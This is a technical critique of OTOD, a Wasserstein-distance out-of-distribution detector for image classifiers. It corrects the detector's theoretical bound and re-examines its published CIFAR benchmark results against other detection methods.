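For a single input, the triangle inequality still guarantees that when the input's distribution changes, its W1 distance to a fixed reference changes by at most the W1 distance between the old and new distributions. KL has no such guarantee. The W1 bound is enough to prove a correct version of OTOD's theorem.

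### OTOD's theorem and its proof

Gao and colleagues offer a theorem about S, the feature part of their score, where high means ID. They assume that the normalised features of each class i follow a Gaussian with mean μ_i, that OOD features follow one with mean μ_ood, and that all these Gaussians have the same covariance. The feature space has diameter D and volume V. For every class i, the theorem states that

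(mean of S over ID inputs) − (mean of S over OOD inputs) ≤ 2 C̃ D V ‖μ_i − μ_ood‖_TV

where C̃ is a constant. The authors describe the guarantee as approximate. Its proof has five steps:

1. Replace the difference between the two means by the sum of the average distances from ID features to u and from OOD features to u.
2. Bound each distance by D times total variation.
3. Drop the two probability densities from the integrals, which leaves 2D ∫ ‖f̂ − u‖_TV df̂.
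4. Replace the integral by V times the value of ‖f̂ − u‖_TV at some point f̂* in the space.
5. Bound ‖f̂* − u‖_TV by C̃ ‖μ_i − μ_ood‖_TV.

The first step is valid, but it replaces the gap between the ID and OOD distributions with the sum of their average distances from u, and no later step compares the two distributions. If ID and OOD features have the same distribution and are 0.03 from u on average, the true gap is 0 but the sum is 0.06.

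The second step needs f̂ and u to be distributions with the same total mass, and dividing by the Euclidean length doesn't ensure that. D would also have to be the diameter of the set of channels that hold the mass, not of the feature space.

Dropping the densities is allowed only if they never exceed 1. A density must integrate to 1, so it can stay at or below 1 only if its region has a volume of at least 1. Unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume in d dimensions. Even if we use surface area instead of volume, the area in 512 dimensions is roughly 10^−377, so the average density is roughly 10^377, far above the limit of 1.

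The last step is the most serious problem. The point f̂* depends on u and the feature space, but not on where the ID and OOD features lie. Suppose ‖f̂* − u‖_TV is 0.3. If the two means are 0.1 apart, C̃ must be at least 3, and if they are 0.001 apart, it must be at least 300. As the means approach each other, C̃ must grow without limit to keep C̃ ‖μ_i − μ_ood‖_TV from falling below 0.3, so no fixed C̃ supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the right-hand side tends to zero.

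The proof does not use the Gaussian assumption. Vectors of length 1 can't satisfy it exactly, because a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix assigns zero probability to the surface of a sphere.

### A bound that holds

A sound bound is available if the detector treats the coordinates of f̂ as d values on a line, each with mass 1/d. Let r be any fixed reference vector, and compare two feature vectors f̂ and ĝ. By the triangle inequality, their distances to r differ by at most W1(f̂, ĝ). Pairing the coordinates in their original order is one valid transport plan, so

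W1(f̂, ĝ) ≤ (1/d) Σ_i |f̂_i − ĝ_i| ≤ ‖f̂ − ĝ‖₂ / √d

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Taking the smaller of two such distances and reversing its sign doesn't increase the bound, so S also changes by at most ‖f̂ − ĝ‖₂/√d.

This makes √d · S a 1-Lipschitz function of the feature vector. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the difference between its means can't exceed the W1 distance between the two feature distributions:

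(mean of S over ID inputs) − (mean of S over OOD inputs) ≤ W1(P_in, P_ood) / √d

Here W1(P_in, P_ood) compares whole distributions of feature vectors in d-dimensional space, with Euclidean distance as the ground cost. The bound requires no Gaussian assumption, contains no unknown constant, and tends to zero as the two distributions become the same. It also holds if u is each vector's mean, because subtracting the mean from each vector can't increase the distance between two vectors.

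If both distributions are Gaussian with equal covariance, one is a shifted copy of the other. W1 is then the length of the shift, and the bound becomes ‖μ_in − μ_ood‖₂/√d. If there are several classes, each Gaussian with that covariance, the single distance is replaced by the average of ‖μ_c − μ_ood‖₂ over the classes, weighted by class size.

For 512 non-negative features, the largest possible W1 is √2, so the gap is at most 0.0625. In the Gaussian case with means 0.5 apart, the gap is at most 0.022. The logit and softmax parts have similar bounds, with the number of classes K in place of the number of features d. The bound for the full OTOD score is the average of the three.

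Users can also apply the inequality in reverse. If they measure a gap of 0.005 with 512 features, the two feature distributions must be at least 0.005 × √512 ≈ 0.11 apart.

### An upper bound never promises separation

Gao and colleagues' theorem puts an upper bound on how far apart the average scores can be. Even a correct bound of this kind allows the averages to be equal, so it can't establish their conclusion that the score "can detect pronounced distribution shifts".

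If every ID input has f̂ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) and every OOD input has the same numbers in reverse order, the two feature vectors are 0.85 apart, so the bound allows a gap of 0.42. The actual gap is 0 for any fixed reference, because sorting makes the two vectors identical. Jaziri and colleagues conclude more generally, from their result on single-number scores, that if another distribution produces the same scores as the ID data, a test based on those scores flags its inputs no more often than ID inputs.

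How well the detector works depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between their averages. Suppose the ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions whose averages differ by 0.005. AUROC is above 99.9% if both have a standard deviation of 0.001, but only 64% if both have a standard deviation of 0.01.

Total variation (TV) limits how well any detector can perform. TV is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under P_in and P_ood, and the detector rejecting an input is one such event. A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs can therefore reject at most 5% + TV of OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is at least 95% − TV. If TV is 0.3, FPR95 is at least 65%.

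A small W1 alone does not limit how well a detector can perform. If the parallel lines are one millionth apart, W1 is tiny, but a detector that reads the horizontal coordinate exactly can tell them apart from a single input. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that W1 does limit the total variation (TV) between two distributions once both have been smoothed with noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, TV is at most W1/(2.5σ). If W1 is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, TV is at most 0.04, so at a 5% false-alarm rate no detector could catch more than 9% of the OOD inputs from the noisy inputs alone.

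### A Wasserstein test for batches

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, treat OOD detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that m test inputs come from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that they come from some other distribution Q. The test statistic is

T = √m · W_p(P, Q̂)

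where Q̂ is the sample of m test inputs. The test rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a critical value λ, chosen on training data so that false alarms occur at a rate α, such as 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects when the inputs really come from Q.

Their theorems cover three cases as m grows:

| Behaviour of √m · W_p(P, Q) | Stated power |
| --- | --- |
| Grows without limit | Tends to 1 |
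| Settles at a value δ below λ | At most exp[−(φ′/2)(λ − δ)²] |
| Tends to 0 | At most α |

A further theorem gives a lower bound on power for finite samples. If √m · W_p(P, Q) is at least Δ, and Δ > λ, the power is at least 1 − exp[−(φ′/2)(Δ − λ)²]. The constant φ′ depends on the distribution, and this form of the bound applies when p < 2. With φ′ = 1, λ = 1 and a true distance of 0.2, the bound is 86% for 225 test inputs and 99% for 400.

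These numbers are too optimistic in high dimensions. The proofs use the triangle inequality to get T ≥ Δ − √m · W_p(Q, Q̂), then assume that the last term stays bounded as m grows. Weed and Bach's lower bound contradicts this assumption for continuous data in more than two dimensions. W_p(Q, Q̂) shrinks no faster than about m^(−1/d), so the last term grows at least like m^(1/2 − 1/d). In ten dimensions, going from 100 to 10,000 inputs makes the term about six times larger. The concentration inequality behind the finite-sample bound also requires a minimum sample size that grows as the distance being tested shrinks, and the proof omits this check.

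The basic idea can be repaired because the same growth affects samples from P. A correctly chosen λ therefore grows too, and the test still detects any fixed shift once m is large enough. But if the shift shrinks as m grows, the argument works only when the shift shrinks more slowly than m^(−1/d), a much stricter condition than the paper's m^(−1/2).

Caron and colleagues add that no test can have high power when √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to zero. The parallel lines with a shift of 1/m are a counterexample, because √m · W_p(P, Q) tends to zero but the horizontal coordinate still separates the two distributions perfectly. The claim holds only if the data contain some noise, or if the TV is small rather than the Wasserstein distance.

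The test needs several inputs because Q̂ must resemble Q. With m = 1, Q̂ is a single point, and its distance from Q is as large as the spread of Q. The triangle inequality then gives a guarantee only if the spread of Q is smaller than the distance between Q and P.

The first experiment does use batches. The researchers generated 500 training examples with 100 features each, driven by two hidden factors with a correlation of 0.6. They fitted a model that recovers the factors, then tested 100 batches, half of which had factor means shifted by between zero and one standard deviation. Tests based on KL, JS and the Wasserstein distance all reached an AUROC of about 95% at the larger shifts, so the Wasserstein distance had no clear advantage. The experiment also avoids the slow estimation rate by fitting two-dimensional Gaussians and using an exact formula for the W2 (squared-cost) distance between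 them.

The two factors also show how W1 and Mahalanobis distance differ. A shift of length 1 has a W1 of 1 in any direction, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0.79 if the factors rise together, as they often do in the training data, and 1.58 if one rises as the other falls. The best possible AUROC for a single input is 71% in the first case and 87% in the second. The AUROCs differ even though W1 is the same because, for Gaussians with the same covariance, Mahalanobis distance determines how detectable a shift is.

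The second experiment scores single images, so the power theorems don't apply to it. The researchers trained a classifier on MNIST digits and used FashionMNIST clothing images as OOD inputs. The Wasserstein distance from the softmax output to the uniform distribution had an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 84.8% for entropy, 84.5% for KL to uniform and 79.9% for the largest softmax probability.

Wasserstein's lead of 0.5 points over entropy is small. KL from the prediction to uniform is log K minus the entropy, so it should rank images exactly as entropy does and get the same AUROC. The 0.3-point difference between them means that the code computed KL in the other direction or that there were numerical or run-to-run differences. If it was the latter, such differences could also explain the Wasserstein lead. The identity also undercuts the paper's argument that distances remove pure noise that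 entropy leaves in, at least for this KL score. The paper doesn't state the ground cost between classes. If it were the difference between digit labels, a fully confident prediction of "0" would be 4.5 from uniform, while one of "4" would be only 2.5 away.

### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, prove that no algorithm trained only on ID data can learn OOD detection across all possible distributions. If the same input can be ID or OOD, the best decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be learned from ID data. Even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection across all such cases only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, though a 32 × 32 colour image has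 256^3072 possible values. With finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each one, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable result on the ID data and on every OOD distribution it might face. These results require error to shrink at the same rate for every case in the family as training data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that relaxing this requirement turns several of the negative results positive. None of these results singles out W1, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

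## Testing a Wasserstein detector: published results and checks

The evidence for OTOD is experimental, since no theorem guarantees that a Wasserstein score will separate in-distribution (ID) inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Gao and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28, with CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The six OOD sets were the other CIFAR dataset, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. The seven baselines were MSP, energy, GEN, ODIN, Mahalanobis, Gram (which checks correlations between channels against those seen in training) and KL matching (which compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class).

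The table gives FPR95 / AUROC in percent, averaged over the six OOD sets, for OTOD and the three baselines closest to it in kind.

| ID data and network | MSP | Energy | GEN | OTOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 38.68 / 89.91 | 49.67 / 90.18 | 41.68 / 90.31 | 34.49 / 90.40 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 37.67 / 91.05 | 46.64 / 91.52 | 44.44 / 91.65 | 31.93 / 91.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.44 / 78.56 | 56.08 / 80.11 | 56.49 / 79.99 | 55.14 / 80.02 |
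| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 55.67 / 80.04 | 55.73 / 81.46 | 54.97 / 81.20 | 55.50 / 81.11 |

OTOD has the lowest FPR95 of all eight methods in three of the four settings, but the highest AUROC in only one, by 0.09 points. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 is lower than the best baseline's by 4.19 points on the ResNet-18 (against MSP) and 2.63 points on the WideResNet-28 (against Mahalanobis, at 34.56%). Gao and colleagues emphasise its larger leads over GEN, which are 7.19 and 12.51 points respectively.

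With ResNet-18, OTOD's gain over MSP is uneven across the near and far sets. On CIFAR-10, almost all of the gain comes from the near sets, where OTOD's mean FPR95 is 42.6% against 53.6% for MSP. On the far sets it is 30.4% against 31.2%. On CIFAR-100, OTOD shows no gain on the near sets (54.9% against 54.6%) and a moderate one on the far sets (55.3% against 58.9%).

### Two quantities called FPR95

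Gao and colleagues don't say which class they count as positive. Their code builds on OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which treats OOD as positive. If OTOD's tables follow that convention, 34.49% is the share of ID images rejected rather than the share of OOD images accepted.

A comparison with Kim and Yoon suggests that the tables do follow it. They ran the same benchmark on ResNet-18 networks and describe a threshold that keeps 95% of ID data. For MSP on CIFAR-100, their AUROC is 78.7%, almost the same as Gao and colleagues' 78.6%, but their FPR95 is 79.9% instead of 57.4%. The results on CIFAR-10 are stranger:

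| Score on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Gao and colleagues | AUROC, Kim and Yoon | FPR95, Gao and colleagues | FPR95, Kim and Yoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 89.9 | 89.9 | 38.7 | 51.3 |
| Energy | 90.2 | 90.1 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| GEN | 90.3 | 90.5 | 41.7 | 41.4 |

The AUROCs agree to within 0.2 points, but MSP beats energy by 11 points of FPR95 in one paper and loses by nearly 12 in the other, most likely because the papers define FPR95 differently. OTOD's lead over GEN on the ResNet-18 is smaller than that swing, and Gao and colleagues don't report it under the usual definition.

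When OOD is the positive class, each OOD set has its own threshold, so the 34.49% is an average over six thresholds. Setting each threshold requires examples of the corresponding OOD inputs, so a user without them can't reproduce the result.

### How FPR95 can improve while AUROC does not

*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) expresses the change in AUROC between two scores, assuming no ties, as the share of ID–OOD pairs that only the new score ranks correctly minus the share that only the old score ranks correctly. If the two shares are equal, AUROC does not change, even if the order near one threshold has changed a lot.

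In this example, six ID inputs (I) and four OOD inputs (O) are listed from the lowest score to the highest, and a high score indicates ID. With so few inputs, at least 95% of a class means all of it.

| Detector | Order of the scores | AUROC | ID rejected when all OOD are caught | OOD accepted when all ID are kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | O O O I I I O I I I | 87.5% | 50% | 25% |
| B | O I O O O I I I I I | 87.5% | 17% | 75% |

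Detector A is badly wrong about one OOD input, and detector B is badly wrong about one ID input. Switching from A to B corrects two pairs and makes two others wrong. B looks far better than A in one column and far worse in the other.

Something similar may explain OTOD's results on CIFAR-10. Its gain would then come from giving lower scores to the few OOD images that look most familiar, while ranking some other images less accurately. This is an improvement for someone who must catch nearly every OOD input and can accept rejecting a third of the normal ones, but it matters less to most other users.

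### The features do the least

Gao and colleagues motivate OTOD with the geometric information in a network's representations, which they say earlier post-hoc methods may fail to capture. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18 doesn't support that motivation very well:

| Parts of the score | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 62.98 | 74.54 |
| Features and logits | 58.68 | 77.98 |
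| Features, logits and softmax | 55.14 | 80.02 |
| MSP, for comparison | 57.44 | 78.56 |

The Wasserstein distance on features, OTOD's central idea, does worse than MSP on both metrics. OTOD outperforms MSP only when it also uses the classifier's outputs, which MSP already uses.

Gao and colleagues report results for three of the seven possible combinations of features, logits and softmax, and all three include the features. They omit the most informative combination, which is logits and softmax alone. If it reached 80%, the features would be unnecessary. This is quite possible, since the energy score gets 80.11% on the same network from the logits alone.

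Tests should also control for the temperature. Zhang and colleagues tested MSP with a fitted temperature, and from their figures the six-set mean AUROC on CIFAR-100 works out to 79.5%, up from 78.6% without it. The 0.9-point gain is more than half of OTOD's 1.5-point lead over MSP. The comparison is rough because the networks and temperatures differ, but some of OTOD's lead may come from the temperature rather than from transport.

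There is no ablation for CIFAR-10, where OTOD's FPR95 gains are largest, so it isn't known which part produces them.

### Weaknesses in the experiments

The baselines leave out k-nearest neighbours (KNN) and ViM, a score that combines the logits with the part of a feature vector lying outside the main directions of the training features. OpenOOD includes both. From Zhang and colleagues' figures, the six-set mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 92.2% for KNN and 91.9% for ViM, compared with OTOD's 90.4%. Their networks seem comparable to those used to test OTOD, since MSP gets 89.8% on them. OTOD has the advantage of needing no stored training data. The baselines Mahalanobis and Gram do need such data, so that requirement can't be why KNN is missing.

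In the CIFAR-10 table for the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis and Gram rows are identical in every column. The numbers probably belong to Gram, because their average AUROC on the near sets is 49.7%, which is closer to the 58.7% Zhang and colleagues measured for Gram than to the 84.2% they measured for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis row also lists the same ID accuracy as the other rows here, but a slightly different one in the other three settings, which suggests that the Gram row was copied. The error probably doesn't change which method has the highest AUROC, since Zhang and colleagues' figures put Mahalanobis at about 87.9% over the six sets.

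Gao and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across training runs. Across Zhang and colleagues' three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of energy's far-OOD AUROC was 0.92 points, ten times OTOD's lead over GEN. FPR95 varies even more. In one of Wang and Xiao's experiments, its standard deviation over three networks ranged from 3.2 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 validation data, depending on the scoring rule, while OTOD's lead over MSP is 4.19 points. Two scores computed on the same network tend to rise and fall together, so the gap between them may vary less than either score, but checking this would require training several networks.

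Gao and colleagues plotted OTOD's performance against the temperature T on the CIFAR-100 benchmark itself and mention no separate validation data. If they chose T from those curves, the published results are somewhat optimistic. OTOD also used a different temperature for each ID dataset, while energy and ODIN used one fixed value throughout.

Finally, OTOD has no ImageNet test, and results on CIFAR are a poor guide to ImageNet. KNN has the best near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc methods in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, but on ImageNet it gets 71.1%, below MSP's 76.0%. The risk that CIFAR results won't carry over is greater than usual for OTOD, because in several ImageNet networks familiar images have more evenly spread activations than unfamiliar ones, and the feature part of OTOD's score would penalise them for it.

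### What the strongest feature scores achieve

Kim and Yoon's results allow the closest comparison with newer methods. The table uses AUROC, which doesn't depend on the FPR95 convention. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score on unit-length features, and MahaVar adds the variance of the distances across classes. The ImageNet column averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B.

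| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 89.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| GEN | 90.5 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| KNN | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| ViM | 90.1 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| OTOD (Gao and colleagues) | 90.4 | 80.0 | not tested |

OTOD is about level with GEN, which also needs no training data at test time. On CIFAR-100, OTOD is 3.8 points behind MahaVar, a much larger gap than between OTOD and any output-based score. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Kim and Yoon tuned hyperparameters on OpenOOD's validation sets, which include OOD images. Still, OTOD's feature part evidently misses useful information in the features.

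A method's performance can depend heavily on the network, which the averages don't show. SCALE and ASH-S, which rescale the activations before computing energy, are the best of Kim and Yoon's main baselines on the ResNet-50, but their mean AUROCs on Swin-B are 63.6% and 23.2%.

Other recent papers report higher numbers under different conditions. Using an ImageNet Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues combined their DAVIS features with KNN and got an FPR95 of 37.2% and an AUROC of 91.6%, averaged over five far-OOD sets, compared with 69.1% and 87.0% for KNN alone. On three near-OOD sets, the combination averaged 59.0% and 82.2%. Their far-OOD sets include SUN and Places, which OpenOOD's ImageNet test doesn't use, so these averages can't go in the table above.

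Hassan and colleagues' best FPR95 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 10.5%, isn't directly comparable with OTOD's 34.49%, because the two papers use different OOD sets and probably opposite conventions. One of Hassan and colleagues' sets is a resized version of LSUN that Zhang and colleagues exclude because artefacts in its images make detection trivial. Gao and colleagues report OTOD's improvement over GEN as "7.19%", which is a difference in percentage points, while Hassan and colleagues report relative reductions. As a relative reduction, OTOD's improvement would be 17%.

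*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with class prototypes at several layers instead of only the last. It reports a mean AUROC of 95.0% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but its test sets overlap with OTOD's only on Textures and Places and include neither of OTOD's near sets. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports 94.8%. Its method trains a small extra network on 5,000 SVHN images, and the remaining SVHN images are one of its three test sets, so the result partly measures detection of a kind of outlier the network was trained on. The batch detector in *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also does better than OTOD on CIFAR-100, but it processes hundreds of test inputs at once.

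### Setting the threshold

A user can set a threshold that keeps about 95% of normal inputs using only held-out in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR test images for validation. With 1,000 scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the 51st score, so the detector rejects the 50 lowest and accepts the other 950.

The rejection rate on new ID data won't be exactly 5%, because the threshold comes from a sample. The rate's standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 validation images and 2.2 with 100. A second held-out set provides a check on the threshold. If the detector rejects, say, 12% of that set, the first set was unrepresentative. A common cause is taking the threshold from training images. These tend to get more confident predictions than new images, which makes the threshold too high.

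Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD. Rejecting 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs produces 495 false alarms. If the detector also catches 60 of the OOD inputs, about one alarm in nine is genuine. At the operating point that OTOD's CIFAR-10 table seems to describe, the detector would catch 95 of the OOD inputs but raise about 3,400 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of the alarms would be genuine. Which operating point is better depends on how serious it is to miss an OOD input.

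### Checks before trusting the score

If the feature, logit or softmax part has an AUROC clearly below 50% on OOD validation images, that part ranks inputs backwards. Each part needs to be tested separately because the average of the three can be 80% even when the feature part is at 40%. Reversing the feature part's sign turns 40% into 60%, but this only works if the direction is the same for every kind of OOD input. If the part is above 50% on some sets and below it on others, neither sign works for all of them, and it is better to drop the part.

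**Simpler formulas.** If OTOD treats coordinates as values on a line and the zero vector is the nearer reference, its feature part ranks inputs by −‖f‖₁/‖f‖₂ and its softmax part by Σp². The tester should run both formulas and MSP on the same images as OTOD, using OTOD's temperature for the softmax. If the rank correlation with the simple formula is exactly 1, the transport calculation adds nothing and can be dropped. If it is lower, the mean vector must be the nearer reference for some images, and the tester should count them. If the mean vector changes the ranking but doesn't raise AUROC, it isn't improving detection.

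Shuffling the coordinates in two ways shows how the code treats a vector. The first shuffle applies one fixed permutation to every feature vector and to the reference u. The second applies a new random permutation to each image's feature vector and leaves u unchanged.

| Reading | One shuffle for everything | A new shuffle for each image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples on a line | No change | No change |
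| Masses, every move costs 1 | No change | Changes, unless all entries of u are equal |
| Masses, cost is the difference in channel number | Changes | Changes |
| One point | No change | Changes, unless all entries of u are equal |

A change in the first column indicates a fault, because the channel numbering is arbitrary. No change in the second column confirms that the score ignores which channels were active, but it isn't a bug.

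With ten classes, the softmax part should score a one-hot vector (a fully confident prediction) higher than a flat one. On the line reading, a score of exactly 0 for a flat vector means the mean vector is wrong (either the input's own mean or a uniform vector rescaled to length 1). On the point reading with u = 1/10 everywhere, the one-hot vector wrongly scores lower (about −0.95) than the flat one (about −0.68). If the code treats coordinates as masses, the zero vector should cause an error.

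The same test on features shows which direction the code assumes, but not whether that direction is right.

The temperature, the weights and u should be fixed before anyone looks at the test OOD sets. For tuning, OpenOOD provides 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that it keeps out of the test. Using them probably gives a small advantage on the Tiny ImageNet near-OOD set, since the images come from the same dataset. Hassan and colleagues avoid OOD data by adding Gaussian noise to ID validation images and treating the results as outliers. A warning sign is a temperature that works well on the validation outliers but clearly worse than neighbouring values on the test sets.

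Settings chosen on one ID dataset can also fail on another. Wang and Xiao chose a rule for moving features towards their likely class on ImageNet, where it raised the validation AUROC by 1.1 points. They applied it unchanged to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where it lowered AUROC on all nine networks. OTOD uses different temperatures for the two CIFAR datasets, which suggests that it may have the same problem.

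**Near and far sets.** Four of OTOD's six sets are far, so they make up two thirds of an average over all six. A detector with an AUROC of 99% on every far set and 55% on both near sets would average 84.3%. That would beat every score in the CIFAR-100 column above, even though the detector would be close to guessing on new kinds of object.
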